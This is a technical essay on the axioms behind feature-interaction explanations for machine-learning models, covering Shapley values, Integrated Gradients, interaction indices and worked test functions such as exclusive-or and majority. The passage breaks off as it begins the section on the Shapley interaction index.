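# Axioms for feature-interaction explanations and the methods that violate them

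## Models, baselines and how joint effects are measured

A feature-interaction explanation assigns a number to a group of two or more inputs to a machine-learning model. The number measures how far the group's joint effect on one prediction differs from the effects its members have separately. The standard example is the phrase "not bad". A model that rates film reviews should rate "this movie was not bad" as favourable. Both "not" and "bad" lean negative alone, so only their combination explains the favourable rating.

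Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, ran two sentiment models on the same sentence. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and their method, Integrated Hessians, showed a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network classified the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

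In the same paper, Janizek and colleagues argued that most methods for detecting interactions fail common-sense axioms that researchers had already proposed for single-feature scores. An axiom here is a property that any acceptable score should have, such as being zero for an input the model ignores. Because they fail these axioms, those methods provably miss interactions that a model has learned, or report counter-intuitive ones.

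### Models, baselines and value functions

A model is a function f that turns an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) into a single number, such as a house price or the raw score for one class. Each xᵢ is a feature, which might be a word, a pixel region or a column of a table. Most of the definitions below can be illustrated with an invented sentiment model that outputs +2 for "not bad", −3 for "bad" alone, −1 for "not" alone and 0 for a blank text.

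The blank text is the baseline, written x', the reference input that stands for "feature absent". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justified using a baseline by noting that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. They suggested a black image for image networks and a zero embedding for text (an embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other choices, such as the population mean, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. Some methods use a baseline implicitly. Janizek and colleagues give the example of Contextual Decomposition, which turns features "off" by setting them to 0.

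The value function v(S) is the model's output when the features in the set S take their values from x and the others take their baseline values from x'. For the invented model, v(∅) = 0, v(not) = −1, v(bad) = −3 and v(not, bad) = 2. A model with d features has 2^d such values, which is more than a million at d = 20. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) subtracts f(x') from every value so that v(∅) is always 0. This doesn't change the scores, because they depend only on differences between values. Replacing a feature's value with its baseline is one way to remove it, and when features are correlated, the choice of removal method changes the scores.

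### Four ways to describe a joint effect

The basic quantity is the discrete derivative. For one feature it is the marginal contribution v(T∪i) − v(T), the change from adding i to a set T that lacks it. For a pair it is

v(T∪ij) − v(T∪i) − v(T∪j) + v(T),

where T, the context, contains neither i nor j. For "not bad" with an empty context this comes to 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6. The 6 has a plain reading: "bad" lowers the score by 3 on a blank page and raises it by 3 after "not", a swing of 6. If two features do not interact in the context T, adding j has the same effect whether or not i is there, and the quantity is zero. A positive value means that each feature raises the marginal contribution of the other, and a negative value means that each lowers it. With more than two features every pair has many contexts, 2^(d−2) of them, and the discrete derivative can differ from one to the next.

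Differentiable models also have a mixed partial derivative, ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measures how fast the slope in xᵢ changes as xⱼ changes. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, relate it to the discrete derivative, whose four inputs form the corners of a rectangle. Dividing the discrete derivative by the rectangle's area approximates the mixed partial derivative when the rectangle is tiny. For a large rectangle, the result is non-zero exactly when no plane passes through the outputs at all four corners.

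The mixed partial derivative and the discrete derivative both equal 1 for x₁x₂, but they can differ for x₁²x₂. Its mixed partial derivative is 2x₁, which is 0 at (0,0) and 2 at (1,1), while the discrete derivative between those points is 1, the average of 2x₁ over the unit square. So a derivative at a single point can be a poor measure of the interaction over the region between the baseline and the input.

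Statisticians define interaction without a baseline. A function contains a statistical, or non-additive, interaction among a group of features when it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of the group. For a pair, *Function Trees* (2024) defines the absence of interaction as f being the sum of two functions, one that does not depend on xᵢ and one that does not depend on xₖ. Tsang and colleagues give ReLU(x₁ + x₂) as an example of a function that cannot be split this way. ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise.

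The definition concerns the whole function, whereas an explanation concerns only the change from a baseline x' to an input x. In the ReLU example, the discrete derivative from the baseline (−1,−1) to the input (1,1) is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. From (0,0) to (1,1) it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because the function is additive over that range. A score of zero would correctly explain the prediction relative to (0,0), even though the model contains an interaction.

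The fourth quantity separates the contributions of sets of different sizes. The Möbius coefficient a(S) is the part of v that belongs to exactly the set S, after subtracting the parts that belong to its subsets:

a(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T).

For "not bad", the coefficients a(T) are −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and 6 for the pair. They sum to v(not, bad) = 2, and in general v(S) is the sum of a(T) over all subsets T of S. Game theorists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) gives a similar example in which feature 1 alone contributes x₁, feature 2 alone contributes nothing, and the two together contribute an extra amount I, so the coefficients are x₁, 0 and I.

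A pure interaction on a set T is a function that takes a constant value when every feature in T is present and 0 otherwise. If T is {1,2} and the constant is 5, the output is 5 with both features present and 0 with only one. When the constant is 1, game theorists call the function a unanimity game. *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, by Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, shows that every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and that the weights are the Möbius coefficients. The discrete derivative of a pair i, j in a given context is therefore the sum of the coefficients of all sets made up of i, j and any members of that context.

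This also gives a quick test for statistical interaction when features are either present or absent. A group interacts if it, or any larger set containing it, has a non-zero Möbius coefficient. So if d features interact, every d − 1 of them also interact, as *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) notes for the general definition. A pair can therefore interact statistically even if its own Möbius coefficient is zero.

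The last term is order, the size of the largest set that an explanation scores. With 10 features, an explanation of order 1 has 10 scores, and one of order 2 has 55, for the 10 single features and 45 pairs. A full list of Möbius coefficients would cover all 1,023 non-empty sets, which is too many to be useful as an explanation. A low order keeps the list readable but leaves larger sets without scores of their own.

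### Scores for single features

Two methods of order 1 supply most of the axioms that researchers later extended to interactions. The older is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members. Applied to a model, it treats the features as players. Add the features one at a time in a random order and record how much v changes when feature i arrives; the Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that change over all orders. As a formula,

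φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [|S|! (d−|S|−1)! / d!] · [v(S∪i) − v(S)],

where the first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i.

In the invented example, "not" changes the score by −1 if it is added first and by 2 − (−3) = 5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 2. "Bad" changes the score by −3 if it is added first and by +3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. The two values sum to 2, the score with both words present. But "bad" gets the same Shapley value as a word the model ignores, although it moves the score by 3 points in either order.

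Shapley proved that his value is the only one with four properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all features. This is the same as f(x) − f(x').
- **Symmetry:** if v(S∪i) = v(S∪j) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- **Null feature:** if v(S∪i) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0.
- **Linearity:** the scores for αv + βw are α times the scores for v plus β times the scores for w.

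Most later theorems about interactions reuse the main step of this proof. In a unanimity game on a set T, features outside T never change anything, so they get 0 by the null-feature axiom. Features inside T are interchangeable, so each gets 1/|T| by symmetry and completeness. Every v is a weighted sum of such games, with weights a(T), so by linearity φᵢ is the sum of a(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) describes this as a sum of interaction terms weighted inversely to their order. For "not" the formula gives −1 + 6/2 = 2, as before. The Shapley value therefore splits every interaction equally among its members and adds each share to that member's main effect, so the two can't be separated using the Shapley value alone.

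The second method, Integrated Gradients, comes from Sundararajan and colleagues and works on differentiable models. It moves the input along a straight line from x' to x, adds up the slope in the direction of feature i on the way, and multiplies by the distance that feature travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, to show why the gradient is needed along the whole line from baseline to input. The output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat after x = 1, so the slope at the input is 0 and a method that uses only that slope gives the feature no credit. Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the line, which is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, and returns 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in output. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

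Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, linearity and versions of the symmetry and null-feature axioms for continuous inputs. It also satisfies implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function get the same scores even if their weights differ. Its scores can differ from the Shapley value. For min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3), Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 all the credit because x₁ is smaller than x₂ everywhere past the baseline on the straight line to the input, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

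### Why uniqueness theorems were attractive

Researchers first argued for axioms because explanations were hard to test by experiment. One common test deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest and checks that the model's score drops, but the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the credit falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which some of the credit fell on the leaf, which may be good evidence for the butterfly. They reported that every test they could think of failed to distinguish between artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the explanation method.

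The methods also disagreed with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. No trustworthy experiment could show which method was best, so a uniqueness theorem looked like a way to choose. Only one method satisfies Shapley's four axioms, so anyone who dislikes its answers has to say which axiom to drop. In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) attribute the rapid spread of Shapley-based explanations to this combination of natural axioms and uniqueness.

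*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) proves that the axioms still determine the value when they apply only to games built from v itself, namely restrictions of v to smaller sets of players, and sums and differences of those restrictions. These games include each pure interaction in v, which is all the short proof above needs. The result largely answers the objection that the axioms constrain all value functions, including sums of models that nobody has built, while the user has one model and one prediction.

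A more serious limit is that the theorem takes v as given, so it doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with x₁x₂ at the input (1,1). With baseline (0,0), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature 1/2. With baseline (1,0), Integrated Gradients gives 0 to feature 1 and 1 to feature 2, because only feature 2 differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, but they explain changes from different baselines.

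Sundararajan and colleagues presented Integrated Gradients as the only symmetry-preserving method among those that integrate gradients along a single path, and acknowledged that methods that average over several paths can also preserve symmetry. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) responded with four new sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Within a stated class of methods, Integrated Gradients is the only one that satisfies each set. The earlier counterexamples are a reason to read the conditions of such theorems closely.

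Tsai and colleagues stress that many different interaction indices satisfy the natural extensions of Shapley's four axioms to pairs and larger groups. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, had to add a recursive axiom to arrive at what is now the Shapley interaction index.

### Four test functions

Four small functions let the reader check all of this by hand. Their inputs are 0 or 1, the baseline is all zeros and the input to explain is all ones. Sarpong and Commey use the first as a running example. The second and fourth come from *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020), and the third, exclusive-or, comes from Janizek and colleagues. None of the formulas contains a squared variable, so each Möbius coefficient is the number in front of the matching product. Integrated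 Gradients and the Shapley value also give the same values for such functions.

| Function | Output at all ones | Non-zero Möbius coefficients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: x₁x₂ | 1 | {1,2}: 1 | 1/2 each |
| B: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ | 3 + c | each single feature: 1; {1,2,3}: c | 1 + c/3 each |
| C: x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ (exclusive-or) | 0 | {1}: 1; {2}: 1; {1,2}: −2 | 0 each |
| D: x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃ (majority) | 1 | each pair: 1; {1,2,3}: −2 | 1/3 each |

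Function A is a pure interaction, meaning that neither feature has an effect alone, and the Shapley values split the joint effect equally between them. The additive function x₁/2 + x₂/2 has the same Shapley values, so they cannot show whether the features interact.

Function B is a linear model plus one three-way term. If c = 3, every Shapley value is 2, the same as for 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃. If c = −3, every Shapley value is 0, although each feature on its own adds 1. The pair {1,2} has a Möbius coefficient of 0, but its discrete derivative is 0 when feature 3 is absent and c when it is present, so features 1 and 2 do interact in the statistician's sense. An explanation of order 2 has no score for {1,2,3}, so its designer must decide how to allocate c.

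Function C outputs 1 when exactly one feature is on. At (1,1), feature 1 adds 1 if it is turned on first and subtracts 1 if it is turned on second, so its average contribution is 0, as is feature 2's. Integrated Gradients also gives 0, because the slope in x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which equals 1 − 2α along the diagonal and integrates to 0. Janizek and colleagues found the same result in a neural network representing exclusive-or, where Integrated Gradients gave both features 0.0 at both (1,1) and (0,0). This violates no axiom, since the output at (1,1) equals the output at the baseline and the scores must sum to zero. However, the scores don't distinguish (0,0), where neither feature has changed from the baseline, from (1,1), where an interaction of −2 cancels two positive effects of 1.

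Function D outputs 1 when at least two of its three features are on. If the features are turned on one at a time, a feature changes the output only when it comes second, which happens in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. An explanation of order 2 has to describe each pair with one number, but a pair's joint effect depends on the third feature. With feature 3 off, the discrete derivative of features 1 and 2 is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because both are needed to reach a majority. With feature 3 on, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either one is enough and the other is redundant.

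## Linearity, symmetry and the null feature

Shapley's linearity, symmetry and null-feature axioms extend to interactions with fairly little dispute, but his fourth axiom, completeness, is contested. I(v, S) is the score that a method gives to the feature set S under the value function v, so I(v, ij) is a pair score and I(v, i) is a main effect. For methods that start from a differentiable model f instead of v, the pair score is Γᵢⱼ and the main effect is Γᵢᵢ.

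### Linearity

For interactions, Shapley's linearity axiom applies to the score of every set S:

I(αv + βw, S) = α·I(v, S) + β·I(w, S).

Janizek and colleagues argue that linearity is useful in practice because people combine models. Suppose a lender averages the outputs of two credit models. With a linear method, the score for the pair "income, age" in the combined model is the average of its scores in the two models, so the lender doesn't have to run the explanation again. Linearity is also useful in theory because, as in Shapley's proof, the scores that a linear method gives to pure interactions determine all its other scores.

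Squared scores break the linearity axiom. For example, one model might compute x₁x₂ and another −x₁x₂. Their discrete derivatives are +1 and −1, and their sum is a model that always outputs 0. The two squared scores add up to 2, but the correct score for the summed model is 0. Doubling a model's output also quadruples its squared score instead of doubling it. Absolute values double correctly, but in the example above they also add up to 2 instead of 0. Both squares and absolute values lose the sign, so a pair like "not bad", with a discrete derivative of 6, gets the same score as a pair with −6.

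ArchDetect, a pair detector by Tsang and colleagues, is not linear because it squares its discrete derivatives. Its score for the average of two models can therefore differ from the average of their scores. For example, if one sentiment model has a discrete derivative of 6 for "not bad" and another has 0, the averaged model has a derivative of 3, whose square is 9, but the average of the two squares is 18.

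Squaring can, however, detect interactions that a linear score misses. In the majority function D, the joint effect of features 1 and 2 is +1 when feature 3 is off and −1 when it is on. A linear score that weights the two contexts equally is 0, whereas the average of the squares is 1. With three or more features, every linear pair score misses some interactions, whatever its weights. A pair then has at least two contexts, and its discrete derivatives there can take any values, so some set of values that are not all zero will cancel in a fixed weighted sum. Squaring seems reasonable for deciding whether a pair interacts at all, but a poor choice for measuring the interaction's size or direction.

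A method can be linear in v without being linear in the model f. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, describe a large family of explanation methods by which behaviour of the model they explain, how they remove features, and how they combine the results into scores. The behaviour is often the output, but it can be the loss or the variance of the output. If v(S) is a variance, doubling f quadruples v, so a method that is linear in v quadruples its scores. If v(S) is instead the output with the removed features set to baseline values, the v of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their v's, and a method that is linear in v is also linear in f. Even then, linearity only helps on the scale on which the models are combined, because adding the raw scores of two classifiers is different from adding their probabilities.

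### Three axioms called symmetry

At least three different requirements go by the name of symmetry, and papers don't always say which one they mean.

The strongest symmetry axiom concerns relabelling. Dhamdhere and colleagues require that I(πv, πS) = I(v, S) for every permutation π of the features, where πv is the same value function with its features renamed. Gevaert and Saeys call this anonymity. In practice, reordering the columns of a table must not change the explanation.

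A method can satisfy the linearity and null-feature axioms but violate symmetry. One such method scores each pair of features by its discrete derivative in a single context, the set of features that come before both members in the table. For the majority function of three features, the pairs {1,2} and {1,3} have no features before them and score 1, while {2,3} has feature 1 before it and scores −1. The three features play identical roles in a majority vote, so the difference in scores comes only from the column order. Dhamdhere and colleagues remove this dependence by averaging over all orderings of the features, which gives each pair 1/3.

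A weaker requirement is that interchangeable features be treated equally. Tsai and colleagues apply it to two features i and j that meet the condition in Shapley's symmetry axiom. For these, I(v, T∪i) must equal I(v, T∪j) for every T that contains neither, as long as T∪i is small enough to have a score. The two features must therefore have equal main effects (when T is empty) and interact equally with any third feature k (when T contains only k).

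Relabelling implies equal treatment, because swapping the names of two interchangeable features leaves v unchanged. The converse can fail. Take any method that satisfies both axioms and multiply all its scores by v(1), the output with only the first column present. Interchangeable features still get equal scores, because all scores share the same factor, but moving another feature into the first column can change that factor, which violates relabelling. This example is contrived and not linear. Under linearity and the null axiom, relabelling and equal treatment are equivalent, as the last part of this section shows.

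The third requirement is that Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ. A method that scores sets satisfies it automatically, because {i, j} and {j, i} are the same set. It constrains only methods that measure how one feature affects the importance of another. One example is Deep Feature Interaction Maps, which Janizek and colleagues describe as a method for genomics. It measures how much the attribution of one feature changes when the value of the other changes.

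Suppose such a method uses Integrated Gradients on x₁²x₂, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). Feature 1 gets 2/3 and feature 2 gets 1/3. Setting either feature to 0 makes the function 0 everywhere on the path, so the other feature's attribution falls to 0. Feature 2 therefore changes feature 1's attribution by 2/3, but feature 1 changes feature 2's by only 1/3. Shapley values avoid this asymmetry. The Shapley value of i is the sum of a(T)/|T| over the sets T that contain i, so removing j deletes the terms for sets that contain both features. Removing i deletes the same terms from the Shapley value of j.

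### Does the input Hessian preserve symmetry?

Janizek and colleagues list equal treatment and Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ as separate axioms. Their equal-treatment axiom, which they call symmetry-preserving, applies when swapping xᵢ and xⱼ does not change the function f. If the two features also have equal input values and equal baseline values, the axiom requires Γₖᵢ = Γₖⱼ for any feature k.

The last phrase is too broad. Take f = x₁ + x₂ with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), where the two features are interchangeable. Integrated Hessians applies Integrated Gradients to the attribution of feature 1, which is the function x₁, and gives Γ₁₁ = 1 and Γ₁₂ = 0. With k = i = 1 and j = 2, the axiom would require these to be equal, so the method fails the axiom as its own paper words it. The paper's proof applies the symmetry of Integrated Gradients to the attribution of feature k. This works only if swapping i and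 j leaves that attribution unchanged, which is true when k is some other feature but generally not when k = i. In the example, swapping x₁ and x₂ turns the function x₁ into x₂.

So k must differ from both i and j, and Γᵢᵢ = Γⱼⱼ must be a separate condition. Tsai and colleagues' wording already has this form, since their set T excludes both features.

The correction matters for a table in which Janizek and colleagues compare methods axiom by axiom, including the input Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives at the explained input. In the 2020 preprint, they wrote that the input Hessian is not symmetry-preserving and used the product of two variables to show why. In the 2021 journal version, they wrote that it is symmetry-preserving, citing Schwarz's theorem.

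The preprint's example is x₁x₂, for which H₁₁ = 0 and H₁₂ = 1. This is a violation only if k may equal i. Setting it beside the sum shows how misleading the broad wording is:

| Method, at input (1,1) with baseline (0,0) | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input Hessian | H₁₁ = 0, H₁₂ = 1 | H₁₁ = 0, H₁₂ = 0 |
| Integrated Hessians | Γ₁₁ = 1/4, Γ₁₂ = 1/4 | Γ₁₁ = 1, Γ₁₂ = 0 |

On the product, the input Hessian fails the broad version and Integrated Hessians happens to pass, which may be why the example seemed to distinguish the two methods. On the sum, the input Hessian passes and Integrated Hessians fails. Neither function has a third feature k, so neither can show how i and j interact with one.

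Schwarz's theorem guarantees that Hᵢⱼ = Hⱼᵢ when the second derivatives are continuous. This symmetry is the third requirement, and it doesn't imply equal treatment. For example, the column-order method above satisfies Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ but gives interchangeable features different scores.

The journal version's conclusion is still correct, but for a simpler reason. Suppose swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes f. By the chain rule, the input Hessian's entry Hₖᵢ at any point equals Hₖⱼ at the point with those two values swapped. If xᵢ = xⱼ, the two points are the same, so Hₖᵢ = Hₖⱼ. The input Hessian therefore satisfies the corrected form of equal treatment wherever the second derivatives exist.

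The condition xᵢ = xⱼ matters because two features can be interchangeable in a formula and still have different Hessian entries. For x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2,5,1), H₃₁ is 5 and H₃₂ is 2, although features 1 and 2 are interchangeable. This also makes the preprint's other negative verdict, on the Group Expected Hessian, easier to defend. That method averages input Hessians over many samples, so for x₁x₂x₃ its entries for the pairs (3,1) and (3,2) are the averages of x₂ and x₁, which are equal only if the two features have the same mean in the data.

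The definitions in terms of f and in terms of v also cover different cases. The two features in x₁²x₂ are not interchangeable in f, so a symmetry test based on f does not apply. But from (0,0) to (1,1) the output is 0 until both features are present, which makes them interchangeable in v. A method that works from v must therefore treat them equally, while Integrated Gradients can give them 2/3 and 1/3 without breaking its own symmetry axiom.

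### Null features and dummy features

Gevaert and Saeys use an example with three features to show what goes wrong without this kind of axiom. The values are v(1) = 1, v(2) = 2, v(3) = 4, v(12) = 3, v(13) = 5, v(23) = 7 and v(123) = 8, so feature 1 adds exactly 1 to every set it joins. A method that scores each feature by the average output of the sets containing it gives feature 1 a score of 4.25. If feature 2 adds 3 more to every set it joins, feature 1's score rises to 5.75, although feature 1 still adds exactly 1.

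A pair score can have the same fault. If the joint output v(ij) is the score, {1,2} gets 3, even though that is just the sum of the two features' separate outputs, 1 and 2. The pair's discrete derivative is 0 both without feature 3 (3 − 1 − 2 + 0) and with it (8 − 5 − 7 + 4).

Feature 1 adds the same nonzero amount everywhere, so it is a dummy feature but not a null feature. The literature often uses "dummy" for both, as Gevaert and Saeys point out, and the papers on the two best-known complete indices use the word differently. Dhamdhere and colleagues, who introduced the Shapley-Taylor index, use it for a feature i that always adds v(i). Their axiom requires the main effect of i to equal v(i) and every larger set containing i to score 0. (As printed, the second condition covers every set containing i, including {i} itself, which would contradict the first, so it must mean sets of at least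 two features.) Tsai and colleagues, who introduced Faith-Shap, have an axiom called "interaction dummy" that applies only to null features and gives 0 to every set that contains one.

The two axioms, read literally, require different things of pairs. In x₁ + x₂x₃, feature 1 is a dummy, so Dhamdhere and colleagues' axiom requires the pairs {1,2} and {1,3} to score 0, while Tsai and colleagues' axiom doesn't apply. A method that multiplies the two features' Shapley values would score a null feature's pairs 0, as Tsai and colleagues' axiom requires, because a null feature has a Shapley value of 0. But in the additive model x₁ + x₂, it would score the pair 1 × 1 = 1, even though the features don't interact.

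A linear method that gives 0 to every pair containing a null feature also gives 0 to every pair containing a feature that always adds the same amount. If feature i always adds c, then v is the sum of a value function in which i is null and c times a function that is 1 when i is present and 0 otherwise. The pair {i, j} scores 0 in the first part because i is null there, and 0 in the second because j is null there, so by linearity it scores 0 in v.

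Linearity and the null axiom make the main effect proportional to c but do not fix the proportion, so a method that doubled every main effect would still satisfy both. The dummy axiom sets the main effect to c. Completeness does too, because when the function depends only on i, every set other than {i} contains a null feature and scores 0, so i receives the full output. Faith-Shap satisfies completeness, so its main effect is c even though it starts from the null axiom, which is weaker than the dummy axiom.

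Both versions concern v, not the model, so when features are correlated, a feature that the model ignores can still change v under some removal rules. Some indices that fit a polynomial to v violate the null axiom, depending on how they weight the sets.

### What the three axioms allow

The three axioms allow only one kind of score. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal restate this theorem by Roubens and Grabisch in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. The theorem uses the discrete derivative of a set S of any size in a context T, Δ_S v(T), which is the sum of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(T∪L) over all subsets L of S. For a pair, this is the familiar four-term expression. N is the set of all features, and v(∅) = 0.

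- A method is linear if and only if I(v, S) = Σ over T ⊆ N of α_T · v(T), for some coefficients α_T that depend on S and N but not on v.
- It also satisfies the dummy axiom if and only if I(v, S) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of p_T · Δ_S v(T), for some weights p_T.
- It also satisfies relabelling symmetry if and only if each weight depends only on the sizes of S, T and N.

The statement also needs to require that the weights for single features sum to 1, since otherwise a dummy feature that adds c would not get an attribution of c. This condition is unnecessary if the null axiom replaces the dummy axiom, as in Gevaert and Saeys' version.

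For a pair {i, j} the proof is short. By linearity the score is a weighted sum of outputs, with one coefficient α_T for each set T. The null axiom then ties the coefficients together. Choose a context T that contains neither i nor j, and consider a value function that is 1 on T and on T∪i and 0 on every other set. Adding i never changes it, so i is null, the score is 0, and α_T + α_(T∪i) = 0. The same argument with j gives α_T + α_(T∪j) = 0. Now consider a value function that is 1 only on T∪j and T∪ij. Feature i is null again, so α_(T∪j) + α_(T∪ij) = 0. The four coefficients therefore have the same size and alternate in sign, and their terms add up to

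α_T · [v(T∪ij) − v(T∪i) − v(T∪j) + v(T)].

Every set of features belongs to exactly one such group of four, so the score is a weighted sum of discrete derivatives. For the empty context, only the second kind of test function is available, but that is enough because v(∅) = 0, so the coefficient of v(∅) doesn't matter.

Symmetry then makes each weight depend only on the size of the context, because renaming features can turn any pair and context into any other pair with a context of the same size. With 10 features, linearity alone leaves 1,023 coefficients for each pair. The null axiom reduces these to 256 weights for each pair, one per context, and symmetry reduces them to 9 weights that all pairs share, one per context size.

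Equal treatment would have been enough for the last step. By linearity, only the scores for pure interactions matter, and by the null axiom a pair scores 0 unless the pure interaction contains both its members. The members of a pure interaction are interchangeable, so all pairs inside it score the same. Two pure interactions that differ in one member, i in one and j in the other, can be compared through their sum. Features i and j are interchangeable in the sum, so their pairs with a shared member score the same. Repeating this comparison one member at a time shows that the score of a pair inside a pure interaction depends only on the interaction's size, so the method doesn't depend on the labels.

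The theorem implies that any method satisfying linearity and the null axiom gives a score of 0 to a pair of features that never interacts, although none of the axioms states this directly. For example, in x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, features 1 and 2 both interact with feature 3 but not with each other. Neither is a null or a dummy feature, but every discrete derivative of the pair {1,2} is 0, so its score must be 0.

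These axioms do not guarantee the converse. A method that sets all the weights to 0, and so gives every pair in every model a score of 0, satisfies linearity, the null axiom and all three versions of symmetry. A method that satisfies these axioms also still satisfies them if the sign of every pair score is reversed.

Fujimoto and colleagues rule out such cases with two further axioms. For pairs, the first requires that if v is a pure interaction on {i, j} with output 1, the pair's score is 1. The pair's discrete derivative is 1 in every context, so the weights must sum to 1. The second requires that no set of up to k features get a negative score if none of those sets has a negative discrete derivative in any context. For each context T, they construct a value function that meets this condition and in which the chosen set's discrete derivative is 1 in T and 0 in every other context. The set's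 score is then p_T, so p_T cannot be negative. Together, the two axioms make the score a weighted average of discrete derivatives. They also allow linearity to be replaced with the requirement that the scores for v + w be the sums of the scores for v and w, since the rule for multiplying by a constant then follows.

They also found that, if the axioms hold for any number of features, every remaining average can be described as the expected discrete derivative when a number x between 0 and 1 is drawn from some fixed distribution and each other feature joins the context independently with probability x. For sets of a given size, choosing an index means choosing the distribution of x.

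Each pair in functions B and D has only one other feature, so its score depends only on the average of x. The table shows six choices, with c = 3 in function B. The Shapley-Taylor row is for an order-2 explanation, where the context is the features that come before both members of the pair in a random order.

| Pair score | How x is chosen | Function B | Function D (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | always 0 | 0 | 1 |
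| Shapley-Taylor index | smaller of two uniform draws | 1 | 1/3 |
| Shapley interaction index | one uniform draw | 3/2 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | always 1/2 | 3/2 | 0 |
| Chaining interaction index | larger of two uniform draws | 2 | −1/3 |
| Discrete derivative with all other features present | always 1 | 3 | −1 |

All six satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, and all are proper averages. They still give different results for whether two voters in a three-voter majority vote help each other, hinder each other or do neither. The results differ because the six count different contexts, and none of these axioms specifies which contexts should count.

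It also makes small errors in the weights hard to notice, because the wrong weights may still define another established index. The formula that Gevaert and Saeys print for the Shapley interaction index is the one that Fujimoto and colleagues give for the chaining index. Code based on it would pass every test of linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but would return −1/3 for each pair in the majority function, where the Shapley interaction index is 0.

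## Completeness: whether the scores must add up to the prediction

An interaction method of order k is complete if its scores for all non-empty sets of up to k features add up to the change in the model's output:

Σ over S with 1 ≤ |S| ≤ k of I(v, S) = v(N) − v(∅) = f(x) − f(x').

The Möbius coefficients of "not bad" (−1, −3 and 6) are complete in this sense. Methods that return a matrix list each pair twice, as Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ, so they would show the 6 as two entries of 3. Doubling the off-diagonal entries makes such a matrix comparable with a list of sets.

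Janizek and colleagues call completeness vital because the scale of the scores would be unclear without it. Linearity, symmetry and the null axiom allow a method to multiply every pair score by ten. If a lender's model takes 40 points off an applicant, a complete method lets the lender attribute, for example, 10 of those points to the pair "income, age".

But completeness only partly fixes the scale. For function A, which is x₁x₂, Integrated Hessians is complete and gives the pair 1/2 in total and each main effect 1/4. Giving the pair 1 and each main effect 0 is also complete. Another complete method uses the Shapley values as main effects and gives every pair in every model a score of 0. This also satisfies linearity, symmetry and the null axiom.

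All complete order-2 methods that satisfy those three axioms do have one thing in common: a feature's main effect plus half of its pair scores equals its Shapley value. By linearity, it is enough to check this on a pure interaction of m features with output 1. Symmetry gives each member the same main effect p and each pair of members the same score q, and everything outside gets 0. Completeness then requires

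m·p + [m(m−1)/2]·q = 1.

Dividing by m gives p + (m−1)·q/2 = 1/m, which is the Shapley value. For each size m, the only choice left is how to split credit for the interaction between pairs and main effects. Janizek and colleagues write that the Shapley-Taylor index provides no relationship between its scores and the Shapley values, but this equation is such a relationship at order 2.

### Why the Shapley interaction index is not complete

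The Shapley interaction index (SII) is a weighted average of discrete derivatives:

I(v, S) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of [|T|! (d−|T|−|S|)! / (d−|S|+1)!] · Δ_S v(T).

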